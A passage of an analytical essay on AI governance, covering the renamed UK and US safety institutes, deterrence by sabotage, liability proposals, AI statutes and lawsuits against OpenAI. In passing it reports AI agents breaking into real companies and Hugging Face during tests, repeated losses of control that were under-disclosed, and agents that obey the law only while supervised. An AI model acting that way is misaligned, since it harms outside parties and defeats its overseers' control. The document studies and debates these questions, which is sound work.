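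Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the parliamentary science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he also kept the concern that had started the field, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

People disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek called the new remit a significant departure, because in November 2023 the institute had set out to explore every kind of risk, including social harms. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, expressed disappointment that the government seemed to be turning from safety to national security.

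On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

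CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. The US Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The department also told CAISI to look for covert, malicious behavior in the AI systems of America's adversaries, whereas alignment researchers worry about such behavior in any system, including American ones. CAISI also had to help protect American companies from foreign regulation, which is unusual for a body that tests those companies' products.

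The word "safety" was easy to replace because people had never agreed on its meaning. Tech Policy Press argued in 2024 that it worked as a "boundary object", a term that lets different groups cooperate while each interprets it in its own way. A civil rights lawyer could support an AI safety institute in the hope that it would study discrimination, and an intelligence officer could support it because of China, but the word "security" fits the officer's concern much better than the lawyer's.

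### What changed besides the names

The British institute's work before February 2025 mostly supports Hogarth's view. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as the strength of their safeguards. All of these subjects would also fit the institute's new name.

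The institute continued some work on social questions afterwards. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support. The report's main findings were about scientific and cyber abilities, and the institute's later cyber tests have drawn far more attention than its social research.

The institute also expanded its alignment work under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on aligning and controlling AI systems, with about £15 million. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. This funding suggests that the institute was concerned about more than criminals and hostile states.

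AISI once described itself as having more than 30 technical staff, and it now reports more than 100 and funding of £66 million a year. Some of this growth may predate its change of name. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article links growing concern about AI to the security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

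Incumbents from AI companies run the institute together with security officials. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Security Institute*, lists Adam Beaumont as interim director. He was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

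The American institute was much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a fraction of the British budget. Its language began to change before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to its research partners removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". That September CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek's weaker, less secure and more likely to repeat Communist Party narratives. Assessing foreign competition had become a regular part of its testing, as Lutnick had promised in his statement.

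Both countries changed their AI institute's priorities as well as its name. They stopped prioritizing research on bias, while research on catastrophic misuse continued or received more money. Britain also expanded work on loss of control, which the American statement had left out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Less than a month after the British renaming, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presented advanced AI as a problem of deterrence between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which had contracts with the Pentagon.

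Their argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, so that each generation builds a better successor more quickly. The first state to start this process might gain a lead that no rival could close. It could then dominate the others if it kept control of the resulting system, but the system could endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would be in mortal danger either way, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

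Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Spies could steal its plans or quietly corrupt a training run. Hackers could cut off a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the building. Sabotage would be far cheaper than the project. A state that understood this would expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so would not attempt one.

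They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and consider mutual inspections. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making more chips at home. They opposed a Manhattan Project-style government programme to build superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended a few months earlier.

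Strategists including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, at a project that might have failed anyway. The victim could treat the strike as an act of war, and could restart the project in a better protected building.

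Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, focused on detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can show a new data centre, but an advance in software may leave no visible trace. DeepSeek had surprised many Americans that January with a strong, cheaply trained model. A state might therefore overlook the project that mattered or attack the wrong one.

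Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states should watch for the automation of AI research, which would take enormous computing power and involve many employees whom spies could target. They did not think deterrence needed a perfectly clear line, and they considered the alternatives worse.

The reply is more convincing about detection than about timing. Leading developers are large organisations, and RAND's study of model weights had already found that keeping out the best state hackers would take years. But finding a project is easier than knowing whether it is a month or three years from success. A state that misjudges this would either risk a war for very little by attacking too early or gain nothing by waiting too long.

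This framing came partly from within AI safety. Hendrycks, already established in the field, borrowed the language of nuclear strategy, with help from two men who knew the Pentagon well, and used it to bring loss of control into a debate about great-power rivalry. The later exchange with Arnold also appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication of Hendrycks's centre. No government is known to have adopted MAIM as policy, though the idea that rival states are a large part of the danger has since become central in Washington.

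### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump put the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force on 4 October 2026. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, named it the Super Intelligence Force. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would largely police itself.

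DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Jay Clayton's new job gave an intelligence chief control of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as Combs (2026) noted in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. His appointment gave the intelligence agencies a stronger position in AI policy without putting a career intelligence officer in charge of it.

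The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It will commission a risk report from the president's science advisers covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The last subject brings back something close to loss of control, which Lutnick's list of examples had omitted 16 months earlier.

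Officials are also building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems early. The task force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility", but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the group is instead trying to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly. That could have some effect, since the Federal Trade Commission can already sue companies that deceive their customers. Existing law would be harder to use against a company that releases a dangerous model without deceiving its customers.

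### The cryptography dispute

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum methods based on different mathematics. Moving the world's computers to these methods will take years, and in 2026 AI models became a new reason to do it faster.

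On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found with AI, on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, called for the move to post-quantum methods to speed up immediately, citing separate discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to it. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

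*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private talks behind these warnings. VandeHei reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

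On 5 December, the day before his article appeared, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly, restricted access to them and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. They did not mention a pause, and they justified continued testing as a way to give defenders time.

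They cited in support Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for foundational work in the field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems. But she argues that cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking for a weakness, their adversaries may still find it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is common among cryptographers.

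Her argument works best against a long or general halt. It is weaker against a short one because it does not account for the risk that an attack, once worked out, could be stolen from a company's computers. A pause would therefore help if foreign researchers were well behind and organisations used the time to replace their encryption. It would do harm if rivals were close, because defenders would know less about which systems to replace first. Officials and companies may have better information about this than outsiders do, but they have not published it.

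On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Both accounts can be true, because the NSA could deny slowing AI in general without denying a request about one kind of research.

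### What officials have changed

Officials removed more from the definition of harm than they added. They dropped bias from the British institute's remit but kept biological and cyber catastrophe, which established AI safety researchers already feared. They also treated rival governments as a much larger part of the problem, both for stealing American research and for developing untrustworthy models. Loss of control stayed on the agenda in Britain and returned to it in Washington, under another name, after the break-ins of July 2026.

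Their effect on evidence is more troubling. Biosecurity and computer security specialists had pushed developers towards trials and tests that outsiders could examine. But in the cryptography dispute, companies disclosed their most important findings privately to the government, and the public received assurances. There is good reason to keep a working attack secret, but outsiders cannot check whether officials have exaggerated or understated the danger.

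The White House accord, CAISI's testing agreements and the NSA's reported request all still formally depend on the companies' consent. But companies probably find it harder to refuse an intelligence agency than to ignore an academic, even when the law allows both.

VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, national security officials can stop a release by objecting to it, which biosecurity and computer security specialists could not do. He does not name the models or explain what legal power the government used, so the claim needs confirmation. He also thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly, which would help explain why power has moved there and not to the much smaller CAISI.

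The record partly supports Fligstein and McAdam. Governments decided which newcomers got a place, and security experts did far better than researchers who study bias. But the American government's hostility to AI safety in 2025 did not destroy the incumbents' agenda, because officials feared many of the same catastrophes. Government attitudes were not an independent cause either, because ministers and presidents became more worried after the models broke into real companies and made progress on encryption, and they learned much of what they knew from the developers.

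In Britain, former laboratory staff and intelligence officials work as partners in an institute that can test models but cannot block them. In the United States, the incumbents' account of the danger has largely survived, but they may be losing the final say to an agency that has not acknowledged having it. The American case therefore does not fit displacement, partition or absorption.

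## Legal scholars, liability and the new AI statutes

National security officials gained much of their influence over AI companies through private talks and voluntary agreements, whereas lawyers work with duties that companies cannot decline. Some legal scholars want to make developers pay for disasters that have not happened yet, and others want to train AI agents to obey the law. California, New York and the European Union have adopted statutes that cover frontier AI. In November 2026, California's attorney general and four non-profits sued frontier AI developers.

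### A price for disasters nobody could pay for

Tort law determines when someone who harms another person has to pay for it. In most American cases the victim must prove negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. A few unusually dangerous activities carry strict liability, which means that whoever does them pays for the damage, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil puts frontier AI in the same class as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

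Gabriel Weil is a law professor at Touro University who had worked mainly on climate change law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that ordinary liability gives developers too little reason to guard against the worst AI risks, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible.

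Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to cover the catastrophe that the developer risked. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

D = (p × L) ÷ q

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, q is the chance of the smaller accident and D is the punitive award. The formula comes from setting the developer's expected payment, q × D, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe, p × L.

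Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of $1,000 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a related accident that a court could compensate, such as deceiving its operators and emptying a customer's bank account. The punitive award in that accident would have to be $100 billion for the developer's expected cost to equal the $1 billion it imposes on everyone else.

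Few companies could pay such an award. A developer with only $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected cost falls to $200 million. It would then refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the danger completely, even though the precaution would be worth $1 billion to society.

Weil therefore adds compulsory insurance. In a February 2026 Harvard talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer responsible for the whole $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion. If the precaution reduced the premium by $1 billion, the developer would save money by taking it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model.

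However, the insurer must also be able to pay. Anthropic told potential investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If no insurer would offer the required cover, a strict insurance rule would amount to a ban on the model. Some people would see that as the correct result, and others as proof that the rule is too demanding.

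The problem is smaller when warning accidents are common. If the related accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the award would need to be only $10 billion, but if the chance were one in 10,000, it would need to be $10 trillion. Weil's plan would therefore work best for dangers that cause minor accidents first, and would do least about a model that behaved well until it caused a disaster.

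Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts this objection in comments on his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He responds by giving heavy weight to elasticity, which here means how far the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces a particular kind of accident.

For instance, the model might have a 1 per cent chance of deceiving its operators and a separate 1 per cent chance of leaking data because of a faulty filter. Awards of $50 billion for each would produce the right expected cost, but the developer could halve that cost by repairing the filter, without reducing the catastrophic risk. If the court instead set the award at $100 billion for deception and nothing for the leak, the developer could save money only by making deception less likely.

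Somebody would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts on AI risk often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and in the example a tenfold difference would raise the award from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the bank account thief had taken $100 million, Weil's $100 billion award would be 1,000 times the loss. Courts might strike down such awards even if a legislature authorised them.

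### How much liability should do

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI. A company that has to pay for the risks it creates will look for the cheapest way to reduce them, and no official needs to know in advance what that is. This is an advantage in a field where developers know far more than regulators do. However, a court usually can't act until somebody has been hurt.

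The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents made the argument more practical. Within weeks, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American tort law already had a suitable framework in its rules on ultrahazardous activities, which carry strict liability. In October, Weil (2026) called for three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

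If Porcaro is right, a judge could hold a developer strictly liable without new legislation. But this kind of liability traditionally covers physical harm to people and property, and the agents at Hugging Face took data. So Weil's doubts about current law look justified in this case, though not necessarily for an attack on a hospital or power station.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, took up strict liability in July 2026. It published a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Developers of the largest models would pay for a catastrophe regardless of fault. Future of Life Institute (2026) defines a catastrophe as any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

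- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- major disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill would make a developer pay only after a catastrophe. It leaves out the most original part of Weil's plan, which would also make developers pay after smaller accidents that might warn of one.

The biosecurity organization SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends protecting developers from liability if they submit their models to independent testing and address the risks found. Weil would use the threat of liability to make developers find the dangers themselves, whereas SecureBio would rely on the testers. Under SecureBio's plan, victims would bear the loss from any danger the testers missed.

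Lawyers and biosecurity specialists have only recently begun to work on these questions together. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recruited Harvard Law School students at the start of 2026, took advice from the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith and devoted an appendix to liability for biological risks. In October, NTI wrote in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) that it was past time for lawyers, biosecurity specialists and the insurance industry to discuss who should be responsible.

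Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Congress has not passed such a law.

### Agents that obey the law

The second proposal, in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is that developers should train AI agents in high-stakes work to be loyal to their users only within the law, and to refuse an illegal order as a good employee would. The paper notes that people use computers to commit crimes, and that an agent as competent as a human expert could commit the same ones. An agent that does whatever its user wants would help a dishonest user to cheat.

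The clearest case in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) is government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving the agents any public power. A civil servant who receives an unlawful order can refuse it, resign or tell a journalist. A ruler who replaced civil servants with perfectly obedient agents would remove that check.

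Earlier scholars had imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can now read statutes and judgments, so developers could train them on a large body of existing law. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of a legal person.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent for giving AI agents legal duties without full legal personality, since Spanish law already recognises entities with that status. Hernandez Delgado is more worried about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it once supervision weakens. If that can happen, law-following AI does not replace alignment research. Researchers would be trying to make agents obey the law, but would find it just as difficult to check whether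 they had succeeded.

The project has grown quickly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day meeting of more than 40 scholars, mostly from law and computer science. In January 2026, Noam Kolt and colleagues used the name "legal alignment" for a broader programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want developers to do more than train models to obey particular rules. Models could also use judges' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, and designers could borrow legal structures that help people trust those who act for them, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

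Law is an attractive target for AI alignment because it already exists and voters in a democracy have some say in it. A company that writes its own values for a model has no comparable authority. But law is often vague. "Reasonable care" requires different things of a surgeon and a lorry driver, and lawyers argue over what it means in each case. An AI agent working at high speed would make thousands of such judgements before any court could correct one.

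Law is also incomplete, since legislators write rules with human abilities in mind, and it can be unjust. An agent that enforced the American fugitive slave laws of the 1850s would have returned people to slavery. O'Keefe replied to critics of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first in an earlier series of forum posts, that he had only ever proposed obedience to a defined set of laws. That deals with the worst cases, but someone has to choose the set. If developers choose it, they regain much of the discretion that law was supposed to take from them.

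Even a law-abiding agent can be wrong about the facts. Anthropic's models broke into real companies while treating them as part of an exercise. A model designed to obey computer intrusion law could have done the same, because attacking a simulated company is not a crime.

### Where the scholars came from

O'Keefe developed his idea inside the AI safety community. He introduced it in 2022 in *Law-Following AI*, a series of posts on forums popular with effective altruists and alignment researchers, and noted that he was not writing on behalf of OpenAI. In one post he warned that an extremely capable AI aligned only with its user's intentions would be lawless by default. In another he advised against relying on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. The two main legal proposals therefore partly conflict, because Weil's relies on making companies pay for what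 their agents do.

The Institute for Law & AI, which published the workshop's proceedings and reprinted Weil's 2024 article, has similar roots. It began as the Legal Priorities Project, which applied effective altruism's methods to legal research and received a grant from the FTX Future Fund. Christoph Winter, one of O'Keefe's co-authors, directs the institute. As in biosecurity, donors worried about catastrophes helped build the group of outside specialists who later joined them.

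Weil is closer to a true outsider, since he has a university post and came from another subject. People already in the field still welcomed him. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, interviewed him at length in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and Nora Ammann recommended his work in *Post series on Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk*, a post on a forum where alignment researchers publish. The only commenter on that post wondered whether people rarely discussed the idea because it was so obviously good.

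Weil and O'Keefe both accept the dominant framing's account of the harm. In Weil's case, the objections show this. According to his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, most of his critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that his proposals could pass, and few dispute the proposals' merits if the risk is real. He also wrote a post asking technical safety researchers to help courts put punitive damages into practice. These researchers would be natural expert witnesses on how likely a catastrophe was, so his plan could increase these incumbents' authority even while it cost their employers money.

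### Whose definitions the legislators adopted

Liability has found less support in legislatures than among scholars. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then took advice from a group of experts whose three leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group emphasised transparency, which was also the focus of the next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

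New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amended text omits the prohibition and closely follows California's. Both states dropped the duty of care, the part closest to tort law, before the law took effect.

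SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
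- evading the control of its developer or user

The last item adds loss of control, which began as a worry among philosophers and forum writers, to the law of the state where most frontier developers are based.

The European Union started from a wider definition. Its AI Act covers "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely from the most capable models. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the act. Signatories must consider that whole range, but they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bengio's working group helped draft the code.

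Developers had already chosen most of these categories. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI used almost the same scale in its 2025 framework.

| Text | Main dangers | Scale of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force since 1 January 2026 |
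| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same | Largely the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | No fixed number | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Company policy |

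Legislators therefore copied the kinds of harm but lowered the thresholds. California's threshold for injuries is far below OpenAI's, and its threshold for damage is at least 100 times lower. That is a real change, because an accident can now legally count as catastrophic without threatening a whole society. The American definitions still exclude discrimination, invasion of privacy and harm to workers, however many people these affect.

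The European code may have had some influence on Google DeepMind's decision to add harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework that April, three months before the code made harmful manipulation a compulsory subject for its signatories. The timing is consistent with European influence but doesn't prove it, because Google had already been studying manipulation for some time.

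### Certified or made answerable

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must explain how they set their thresholds, protect model weights and use outside assessors. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about how they follow the framework. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

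Field theory gives a reason to be suspicious of this arrangement. Fligstein, in *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance*, observes that dominant groups keep their power when the state writes their practices into law and enforces them. California has done something like this by requiring every large developer to describe its risks in a framework, a format that incumbents invented. A company that considered thresholds the wrong approach to safety would still have to publish some. Officials who read these documents every year may also come to see the problem as the companies do.

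The argument for California's law is that it legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the state can fine it, and whistleblowers who report it have some protection. The size of the fine weakens this argument, since $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

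A bigger weakness is that companies can still change their promises. A developer that materially revises its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. Weil's proposal avoids this problem because a developer's liability would depend on the danger it created, not on what it had promised.

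European law goes further and requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. On paper, this gives the Commission a power over releases that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks and American officials have not openly claimed. But it applies only in Europe, and a developer could respond by releasing its models elsewhere first.

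California's SB 53 fits the events of July 2026 badly. The break-in killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law also makes developers report certain smaller incidents, but they must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct qualified. When the state sued OpenAI, it relied mainly on much older law.

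### California against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the break-in. On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it.

Bonta's first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and constant supervision that it did not provide, and that it was unfair to develop such capable models without matching safeguards. His second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. States have used this doctrine against polluters and opioid makers. California's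 Civil Code sections on public nuisance date from 1872.

These claims do not require a theory of alignment. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses the "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI that had surrounded the break-in. He calls the break-in the foreseeable result of using a flawed environment to test models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous, and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His argument puts a frontier developer in much the same position as a chemical company with a leaking tank.

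Bonta partly keeps the dominant framing, quoting current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their fear makes the company's alleged carelessness look worse, but his legal claims could succeed even if the employees were wrong.

The investigation also produced new evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a challenge every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office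 and published detailed reports on the incident (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and repair the nuisance. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could count far more violations, for example one for every misled customer. Even so, the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

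Other states had sued first. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits filed on 14 October, with many claims that resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) compares these suits with California's. Most of the other states treat the break-ins mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims. Some of the other states want OpenAI to stop developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards, and California asks for less specific changes. A commenter on Vinyas's post thought the case would move too slowly to matter unless the state asked for an early injunction.

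### Four non-profits against the industry

The other November suit seeks to stop far more. On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

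Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely on the same competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", then state that the defendants "are not wrong".

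The plaintiffs use the dominant framing of AI risk against the executives who did most to spread it. Those executives had used warnings about AI to argue for careful development by companies like theirs. The plaintiffs argue that someone who believes such warnings has no right to continue developing AI.

The suit faces harder legal problems than California's does. Under the competition law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice, but a state attorney general does not have to. The plaintiffs also want a judge to halt most of an industry over harm that mostly has not happened yet, and courts usually leave decisions of that size to legislatures. An executive's fear is useful evidence that a company knew of a risk, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

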